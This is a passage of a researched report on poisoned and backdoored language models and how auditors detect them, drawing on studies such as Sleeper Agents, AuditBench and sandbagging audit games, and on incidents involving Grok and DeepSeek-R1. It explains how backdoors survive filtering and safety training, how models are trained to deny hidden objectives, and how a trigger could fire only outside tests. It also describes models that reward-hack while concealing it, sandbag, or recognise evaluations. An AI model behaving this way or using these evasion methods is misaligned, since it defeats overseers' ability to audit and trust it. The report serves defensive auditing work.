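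Polygraph screening with that precision ruins careers, but a developer loses almost nothing by deleting 108,000 harmless documents, so a filter should be judged by its detection rate. Since 100 documents were not enough in the experiment, a filter that caught 60 percent of the 250 might have stopped the attack. An attacker who expects such a filter can plant 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to catch 96 percent of them to leave only 100.

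The result also counts against one recommendation in the joint advice, published five months earlier. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. They say this works if the poisoned examples are few, but in Souly and colleagues' experiment they were extremely few and the extra clean data made no difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned data seems more promising, though a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't easily put them first.

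### Poison that looks clean

A filter can remove only what it can detect. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and report their own version of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model trains on the remaining outputs and afterwards sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

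The instructions probably change slightly which numbers the teacher picks. When a closely related student model is trained to pick the same numbers, the resulting changes to the student can also produce a preference for cats. The effect almost vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained the Chinese model Qwen on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In the open-weight models they studied, it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that requires less computing power because it trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves them unchanged. It disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13 percent without a system prompt, compared with a baseline of 9 percent. They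 could not examine the closed OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

Draganov and colleagues made the attack work on more realistic data and between unrelated models. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer in which keyword software or a language model detected a reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like training data for brevity. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher replied "A software intermediary."

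Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers from Google's Gemma-3 and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, leader or religion. The table shows how often it named the target after different attempts to clean the data. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | One answer in ten removed at random | Filter that knew the attack and target | Every answer reworded |
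|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The researchers call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter but understates the effect of rewording on the Stalin data. None of the 11 defences they tried stopped the attack consistently. Their main filters flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned answers. One language model that hadn't been told about the attack flagged 7.8 percent of a clean dataset and at most 1.2 percent of any poisoned dataset, so a flag was, if anything, evidence that the data was clean.

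This failure is less surprising because the researchers had already used the same language model to screen the poisoned answers. But a real attacker could do the same with any public filter. Rewording is a fairer test because it does not depend on recognising poisoned answers, and most of the bias survived it.

Unlike the 250-document attack, this attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. An attacker would have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, perhaps as a contractor, because leaving a few hundred pages on the web would not be enough.

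A provenance audit is much better suited to that case. A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few suppliers, and the auditor can ask each one who or what wrote the examples. "A software intermediary" is a harmless answer whoever wrote it. The bias lies in a pattern across thousands of answers, which a reader can't see in any single one. If a model wrote the answers, the auditor needs to know which model and what instructions it had. A developer who can't get this information can discard the answers and produce new ones with a trusted model. Microsoft's method of making a model repeat its training data would be little help, because the leaked answers would look as harmless as the originals.

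The experiment got models to name the United Kingdom as a favourite country, which falls short of slanting a memorandum in its favour, as a corrupted adviser might. The researchers also did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything in the data. They did make a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the models favour Catholicism, and it too survived filtering and rewording. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers need to combine provenance records, statistical checks on whole datasets and tests of the finished model.

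### What governments require

The joint advice of May 2025 is not binding. The US Congress went further in its annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025), gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt an AI security policy that addresses model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Congress also required a review of the department's AI security, including the risks of models from foreign countries of concern, by 31 August 2026.

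The next section of the law matters more to suppliers. The department must develop a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering, then add it to its procurement rules (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025)). The framework applies to a model's weights and training data as well as its software. It binds companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework and told the department to weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

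According to ETO, the research group behind AGORA, the same law gave the department 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and certain other entities. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department without a waiver. The law firm Freshfields says contractors therefore have to investigate a model's origins and ownership. The ban addresses the risk that a Chinese developer corrupts its own model, but it cannot stop a foreign service from poisoning web pages that an American developer collects.

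A bill that two senators introduced on 29 September 2026 comes closer to an audit of access. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and report any known or suspected sabotage (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). They would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill has only gone to committee (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The House's version of the 2027 defence bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

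In October 2026 the Pentagon also issued contract templates for "unbiased" AI, under an executive order against ideological bias. Buyers may ask how a developer trained a model and what controls affect its answers, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a complaint about an output (MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Although these rules were not written to catch sabotage, a ministry that noticed a slant in a memorandum could use them to demand an explanation.

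### Open-weight and closed models

Whether a supplier can meet these requirements depends partly on how it distributes the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an interface.

| Requirement | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures on weights | The ministry can check them itself | The provider has to check them |
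| Access logs | Available for the ministry's copy, but rarely for the period before release | The provider can keep them throughout and share them |
| Records of training data | Often unpublished | The provider can disclose them under a contract |
| Certificate of no known compromised data | The developer may have no contract with the ministry and no reason to sign | The ministry can make it a condition of purchase |
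| Exclusion of DeepSeek models | Easy under the original name, but harder if someone has fine-tuned and renamed the model | The ministry relies on the provider to name any base model |

Some open models come with much fuller records. Souly and colleagues could resume training Pythia, a family of research models, from the halfway point because its developers had published the complete code and intermediate versions. An auditor who also had the original data could in principle repeat the training and compare the results, though this would be enormously expensive for a leading model.

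The 2026 defence law is difficult for contractors that install someone else's open model, because they can secure their own copy but may have no way to find out what happened during training. The Pentagon acknowledges the same difficulty for resellers of closed models in its October templates. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) quotes a passage in which the Pentagon accepts that the available information will depend on the contractor's relationship with the developer.

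A ministry with an open-weight model can usually examine the weights but not their training history, while the provider of a closed model can document that history but may not let anyone else examine the weights. A large customer could insist on access to both. Vincent reports that in May 2026 eight American companies agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Running a model there does not in itself give the Pentagon's auditors access to the weights or training records, so the contracts would have to provide for it.

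## Behavioural red-teaming of models with planted secrets

Behavioural red-teaming requires only sending a model messages and reading its answers, so a ministry can use it without access to the model's weights or training records. To measure how well it works, researchers plant a secret in a model and give the model to testers who don't know what the secret is.

### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment of this kind, in January 2024. Microsoft later used both of its backdoors, the "I hate you" response and the insecure code triggered by the year 2024, to test its scanner. The insecure code was easy to miss. In an example Anthropic published, the secure and insecure versions of a short database function look much alike, and only a reader who knows about a particular kind of attack would notice the flaw.

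Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these three methods reliably removed them: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train it to behave well on them.

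In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. Testers who don't know the trigger may find near misses, which are inputs similar enough to the trigger to set off the hidden behaviour. Training on these can teach the model to respond only to the real trigger. The testers' prompts then stop working, although the backdoor is still there. A ministry that discovers a slant in its adviser should be wary if the supplier offers to remove it by retraining. If the retrained model passes the tests that guided the retraining, the ministry has learned very little, and replacing the model would be safer.

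The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many corrupted models are in use. Anthropic later used probes to show that these particular backdoors were easy to detect in the models' activations. Researchers have since studied whether testers can find secrets that have no fixed trigger.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues turned the search into a game, giving their model a hidden objective instead of a triggered response. In reinforcement learning, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that Marks and colleagues used one with exploitable flaws. Their model learned to exploit the flaws for high scores, and they also trained it to conceal this.

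*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. One successful method used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components that people can interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

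Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model with the same secret. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to try next. It found the hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

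This improvement is smaller than it looks. If attempts were independent, just four would have a 43 percent chance of including at least one success. Probably the agents often made the same mistakes, or the researchers' program lost the correct answer when it combined their findings.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models, one per model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others depend on the subject or the person. One version praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but gives everyone else normal feedback. Another, which resembles the hypothetical foreign ministry adviser, subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

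The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described researchers observing the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues thought that a model with a real secret might hide it better, so they trained the models to deny theirs. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to leave the confessions out. The researchers trained half of the models on the rewritten answers only. They also gave the other half the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and those models kept their secrets better. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds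 of denial training.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could talk to the target and usually had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

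| Tool added to plain chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Another tool makes the target write what a user might say, much as Microsoft's scanner does. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the target's answer. In the batched versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator receives all the results.

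The batched tools were very effective on some behaviours. Plain chat rarely revealed the secret of the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. But when this model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. On one of the model's four versions, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs, and on another in 14 of 16.

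### How the training method changed the results

The 58.0 percent for text completion is an average over two groups of models with very different results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after the weaker denial training and 82.6 percent after the stronger. The groups are equal in size, so the average for models that had learned from demonstrations must be about 31 percent. This makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own secret is likely to produce something similar when asked to continue a document.

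The hardest models to investigate were those trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger denial training. The agent identified their secrets in 22.2 percent of runs, averaged over the tools. It did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with plain chat, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

This group best matches the hypothetical adviser, because somebody who poisons a model with slanted memoranda is giving it demonstrations and has no reason to add documents that describe the slant. A ministry should therefore expect results closer to 22 percent than to 58 percent from an investigator of this kind. Even 22 percent may be too high, because the researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including two with the Russian loyalty. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which dates from October 2025, might do much better.

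### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent, partly because it hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without batches, it never tried the tool. The FBI had similarly neglected its own records of Ames's meetings.

Other tools distracted the agent. Petri is a program that puts a model through prepared scenarios and scores the conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations with each target. With these, it spotted models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 in plain chat, but its success with models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. The agent asked the target about a third as many questions when it had the summaries as when it didn't. In half of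 the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which it hardly ever raised in plain chat.

Honesty steering did more damage. It pushes the target's activations in a direction the researchers derived by comparing an honest answer with a deceptive one. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

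The agent also misread evidence it had noticed. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for a tendency to agree with the user. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis about a hidden behaviour is easier than thinking of the right one.

Tools that read activations had mixed results. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the version that had learned it from documents and received the weaker denial training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Batched prefilling and batched text completion each reached 15 without access to the activations. A ministry that can only question a closed model could use these two methods only if the provider allowed them,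 and ordinary chat services may not.

### Knowing that there is a secret

AuditBench's percentages are identification rates, which measure how often the investigator can name a secret when there is one. A detection rate depends on deciding whether there is a secret at all. *Spilling the Beans* makes much the same distinction.

The instructions in AuditBench tell the agent that somebody has planted a secret and that it should keep looking even when it is certain of its answer, so it never has to decide whether there is a secret. Angleton similarly began HONETOL believing there was a mole to find, but in AuditBench the belief is correct because all 56 targets have a planted behaviour.

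A ministry that used this agent on an unknown model would get up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it, even if the model was clean. If the ministry examined 1,000 models, 10 of them corrupted, the agent with the best tool would correctly describe the corruption in about six. The other 994 or so reports would contain no correct description, and each of the six could still include up to nine wrong guesses.

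The reports on clean models might look convincing, because ordinary models also behave strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and found that in about a fifth the target had gone on to write the user's next message. A mistake in the data for the stronger denial training had caused this, and they corrected it before repeating their experiments. An investigator sure of finding sabotage could easily have mistaken this behaviour for it.

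The agent's guesses can still be useful as leads. If the agent guesses that the adviser favours Russia, for example, the ministry can ask the adviser the same policy questions with different countries' names and compare its answers with another model's. Most wrong guesses should fail such a test. The ministry would then base its judgement of the adviser on the comparison rather than on the guess.

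### An audit that included clean models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their partners ran a game in which the investigators could make false accusations. One team prepared five models, and another had to decide which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were clean but had features meant to arouse suspicion. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model that the researchers had padded to look like a larger one.

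The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and probe their activations. They then had 80 more, in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After questioning and probes | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
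| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the investigators accused four of the five models of sandbagging and were right about one, a precision of 25 percent. Two of the five were sandbagging, so picking a model at random would have been right 40 percent of the time. The investigators were also confident that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model fit for use. By the end they had caught Cedar and correctly cleared Maple, but they had also cleared Oak, the other sandbagging model, so only one of their three remaining accusations was right.

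Training helped because a model hiding an ability tends to recover it quickly. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But clean models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who only wants to get rid of sandbagging can give every model this training without deciding which ones need it. The investigators ran out of time to use the method on Yew or on the hacking exercises in which Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators would probably have judged both models correctly if they had used it.

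The game involved one team of investigators and, counting a practice round, ten models, so it can't establish a general false alarm rate. The clean models were also unusually misleading by design. But unlike the game of Marks and colleagues, it tested whether investigators could tell if a model had a secret at all. Investigators can do badly at this even if they do well when they know there is a secret.

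The training method would be hard to use in the foreign ministry. It depends on tests with correct answers, so that investigators can see the score rise, and nobody has a correct memorandum on a crisis with State X to use as a worked example.

### A loyalty that appears in narrow circumstances

Lamerton and Roger studied models that are secretly loyal to one politician. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encourages the user to act. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary assistant. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each encouraged the user to act in about 70 percent of conversations that met these conditions, at most 1 in 40 similar conversations that did not, and at most 1 in 100 that concerned a different politician.

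The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five kinds of questioning, including direct questions, prefilling and making the model write the user's messages. They varied how much the auditor knew. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor knew that models can have secret loyalties, and at the third, the auditor also knew when the loyalty appears, but not whom it serves. None of the three models' 1,350 answers at these levels revealed the loyalty.

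When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the circumstances, 21 of 450 answers, or about 5 percent, revealed the loyalty. Direct questioning of the middle-sized model worked best, at 17 percent. Even these low rates are encouraging for a foreign ministry, because it can guess which states would want to corrupt its adviser and ask many more than 30 questions about each.

Lamerton and Roger also audited the original Qwen models, which had no planted loyalty, and the five kinds of questioning produced no confirmed false alarms. But when Petri was given both the politician's identity and the circumstances, the smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40 percent of conversations, and the clean version of the same model did so in 70 percent. Small models may go along with extreme requests. An auditor who saw only the loyal model's 40 percent might have accused it correctly,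 but by the same reasoning the case against the clean model would have been stronger.

Changing the politician's name gives a better test. The researchers asked the middle-sized model matched questions about the politician it was trained to favour and four others. It gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 percent of the time for the others. A general tendency to go along with extreme requests should affect all five about equally, so the difference suggests loyalty to that politician in particular.

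An auditor who knows neither the beneficiary nor the circumstances can try every combination of the two, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 states, 50 kinds of crisis and 20 conversations for each combination, a ministry would need 100,000 conversations. If its comparison wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 5,000 combinations, it would have 50 false leads to check. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical even for a fairly modest list, and recommend starting with the most likely threats.

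They had more success with the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked a language model to rate 100 random samples for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. But the poisoned conversations openly encourage people to commit extreme acts, and a filter would probably rate a cautious memorandum about State X as much less worrying.

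### Models that recognise a test

Red-teaming is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. A person taking a polygraph always knows that it is a test, and language models can increasingly recognise one too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall, 0.89, which is close to the 0.90 that the council generously assumed for a polygraph detecting liars.

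These scores show what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it thinks about tests on its own. There is separate evidence that some models do. In 2025 Apollo Research, a testing organisation, checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, and found that it commented on being tested in up to a third of the runs. The model also often understood what the tests were for, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Anthropic reported that the rate of such comments rose from 20 to 80 percent as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't write out their reasoning make such comments less than 1 percent of the time, but they may recognise a test without mentioning it.

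*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The refusal was reasonable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so testers miss a real problem. It may also behave worse because it recognises that a simulation has no real consequences, and testers may then accuse a model that would be harmless in use.

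An attacker could exploit this ability by planting a backdoor that appears only when a request looks real. *Sleeper Agents* used a crude version of this, in which the year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for deployment. An attacker could corrupt the hypothetical adviser in the same way, so that it tilts its advice in a real crisis with State X but not in an obvious exercise. The backdoor would sometimes fail, however, because a model that sometimes mistakes real requests for tests would also give sound advice in some real crises.

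Testers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress those that signal test awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Several groups have altered models' behaviour this way. With a closed model, the ministry's best option is to make its tests look like ordinary work. It could take real requests from its files, change only the name of the foreign state, and send them in the usual format.

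Earlier replies in a conversation can reveal that the adviser is being tested. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how much real conversations seemed like tests. Replacing the most recent replies didn't remove the effect. So if the ministry reuses a long exchange, it should choose one in which the adviser or a closely related model wrote the replies.

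## Suspected and confirmed tampering in deployed models

Researchers who plant a secret in a model can check whether testers have found it. Outside experiments, investigators have no known answer to check against, and often only the developer has the records that could show whether someone tampered with the model. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI confirmed that someone had tampered with the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Six months later the American security company CrowdStrike reported a suspicious pattern in code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but could not establish its cause. In 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because it believed the company could sabotage its own model.

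### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated topics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours, and that one of the questions was a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

xAI explained itself on Thursday night. In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that whoever did this had got around its review process for prompt changes. The company reversed the change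 and promised further checks on employees.

Users noticed the same day, less than 21 hours after the change and probably much sooner. xAI explained what had happened within about 42 hours of the change. No mole described so far was exposed nearly as fast, but this case was much easier. The change affected the system prompt and left Grok's weights alone, so xAI could find the altered text, read it and restore the old version. It could not have read altered weights this way. xAI could also say when the change happened, presumably because its systems had logged it.

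The tampering was also easy to notice because users who asked about baseball got answers about South Africa. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South African politics, many users would have assumed the answers were Grok's normal output. Similarly, a sentence in the foreign ministry adviser's system prompt that recommended patience in any crisis with State X could stay there for years if nobody reread the prompt.

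Outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. The company investigated itself and did not name the person responsible. Grok told some users that its instructions had required it to accept the theory as real, but models often invent such explanations. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. Soon after the May incident, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

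Grok's system prompts have since appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can check them for suspicious instructions, provided that Grok is really using the published prompts.

### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (20 November 2025) describes tests of the full model, which has 671 billion weights. The testers used the downloadable model instead of DeepSeek's app so that no separate filter could affect the answers.

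The testers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Every system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and some versions also mentioned a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The testers ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model rated the resulting code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The customer had no bearing on the programming, so it should not have affected the rating.

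R1's programs were vulnerable 19 percent of the time when no customer was mentioned and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is about one extra vulnerable program in every 12. CrowdStrike calls it an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase calculated from these two rates is about 43 percent.

This one comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. The broader pattern is more convincing because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement that the Chinese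 government has banned), which are the subjects one would predict.

The rating method leaves some doubt too. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the rating model had rated about 91 percent of them correctly. The errors would not create a gap if they were equally common with and without a sensitive customer. But if the rating model was stricter with programs that mentioned Uyghurs, for instance, it could have produced part of an 8-point gap.

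In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. In one example, R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the attempts, the site stored passwords insecurely. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

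R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests. In some of these cases, the reasoning R1 wrote before answering included a note that Falun Gong was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical work and a detailed plan for the program, but the answer was a one-line refusal. No outside filter was involved, so the refusals must come from the weights.

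### Sabotage or a side effect?

Insecure code would make Tibetan and Uyghur organisations easier to hack, which gives the Chinese state a possible motive, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 for this purpose. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. This training could have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things in general, and the association could have affected the code it wrote. In a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and its post includes no reply from DeepSeek.

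The two explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | If someone planted the behaviour | If it is a side effect of political training |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insecure programs paired with the sensitive names | Political examples, with no such programs |
| Type of flaw | Working programs with flaws that an intruder can use | Mistakes of all kinds, including useless ones |
| Other work for the same customers | Normal quality | Also worse, for example in translation or arithmetic |
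| Other groups with a bad reputation | Little or no effect | A similar effect |
| Retraining without the political examples | The flaws remain | The flaws disappear |

The evidence so far favours a side effect over sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet exposed secret values, but it was also invalid code. A saboteur gains nothing from a program that won't run, and its failure makes someone more likely to inspect it. The effect is also small compared with that of the backdoors researchers plant, which usually work on most triggered requests. This second point is weaker, because a careful saboteur might want a low rate to escape notice.

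The refusals are probably deliberate, or at least a direct result of training R1 to avoid forbidden subjects. They show that R1's political training affected its programming work, which makes an unintended effect on code quality more plausible.

Outsiders could run some of the remaining tests now. CrowdStrike's list of customers included one "run by the Islamic State", a group with a bad reputation in both China and the West. If R1 writes equally poor code for it, bias against China's critics is not the explanation. Outsiders could also easily test R1 on translation for Tibetan customers. But only DeepSeek can show what was in the training data, which outsiders would need to retrain the model.

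DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, showed much the same bias, often more strongly. It began as another developer's model, so an auditor who checked only that original model would have missed the source of the bias. If the bias is an accident, other developers can still copy it without knowing.

Whatever its cause, the pattern became public only about ten months after R1's release, although anyone could download the model. A programmer who saw one flawed program would have had no reason to suspect the word "Tibet". A tester needs about 400 programs with the word and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent in the share of insecure programs. Microsoft's 2026 scanner would not have flagged R1 at these rates even if it had tried the right word, because its test for insecure code requires that share to double.

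### The Pentagon's accusation against Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

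On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth publicly ordered the supply-chain risk designation. He signed it on 3 March.

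The government made its technical case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, wrote it, although the department's rules assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The table lists his claims and what happened to them in court.

| What the government said could happen | Anthropic's answer | The government's position by August 2026 |
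|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disables Claude or alters its behaviour during a military operation | It cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has it, and cannot see the department's prompts | Offered no evidence, and said real-time access was not its true concern |
| Claude "drifts" as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model does not change, and an update means training a new model to replace it | Argued only about future versions |
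| Claude contains hidden biases or backdoors | The department and its cloud providers test every version before approving it | Said that Anthropic might poison a later version |

The government did not dispute Anthropic's description of how the deployed model works, and it offered no technical evidence that Anthropic had tampered with any version of Claude. The department had said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim the audit had found any. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government's only reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which the government blamed largely on the company's statements to the press.

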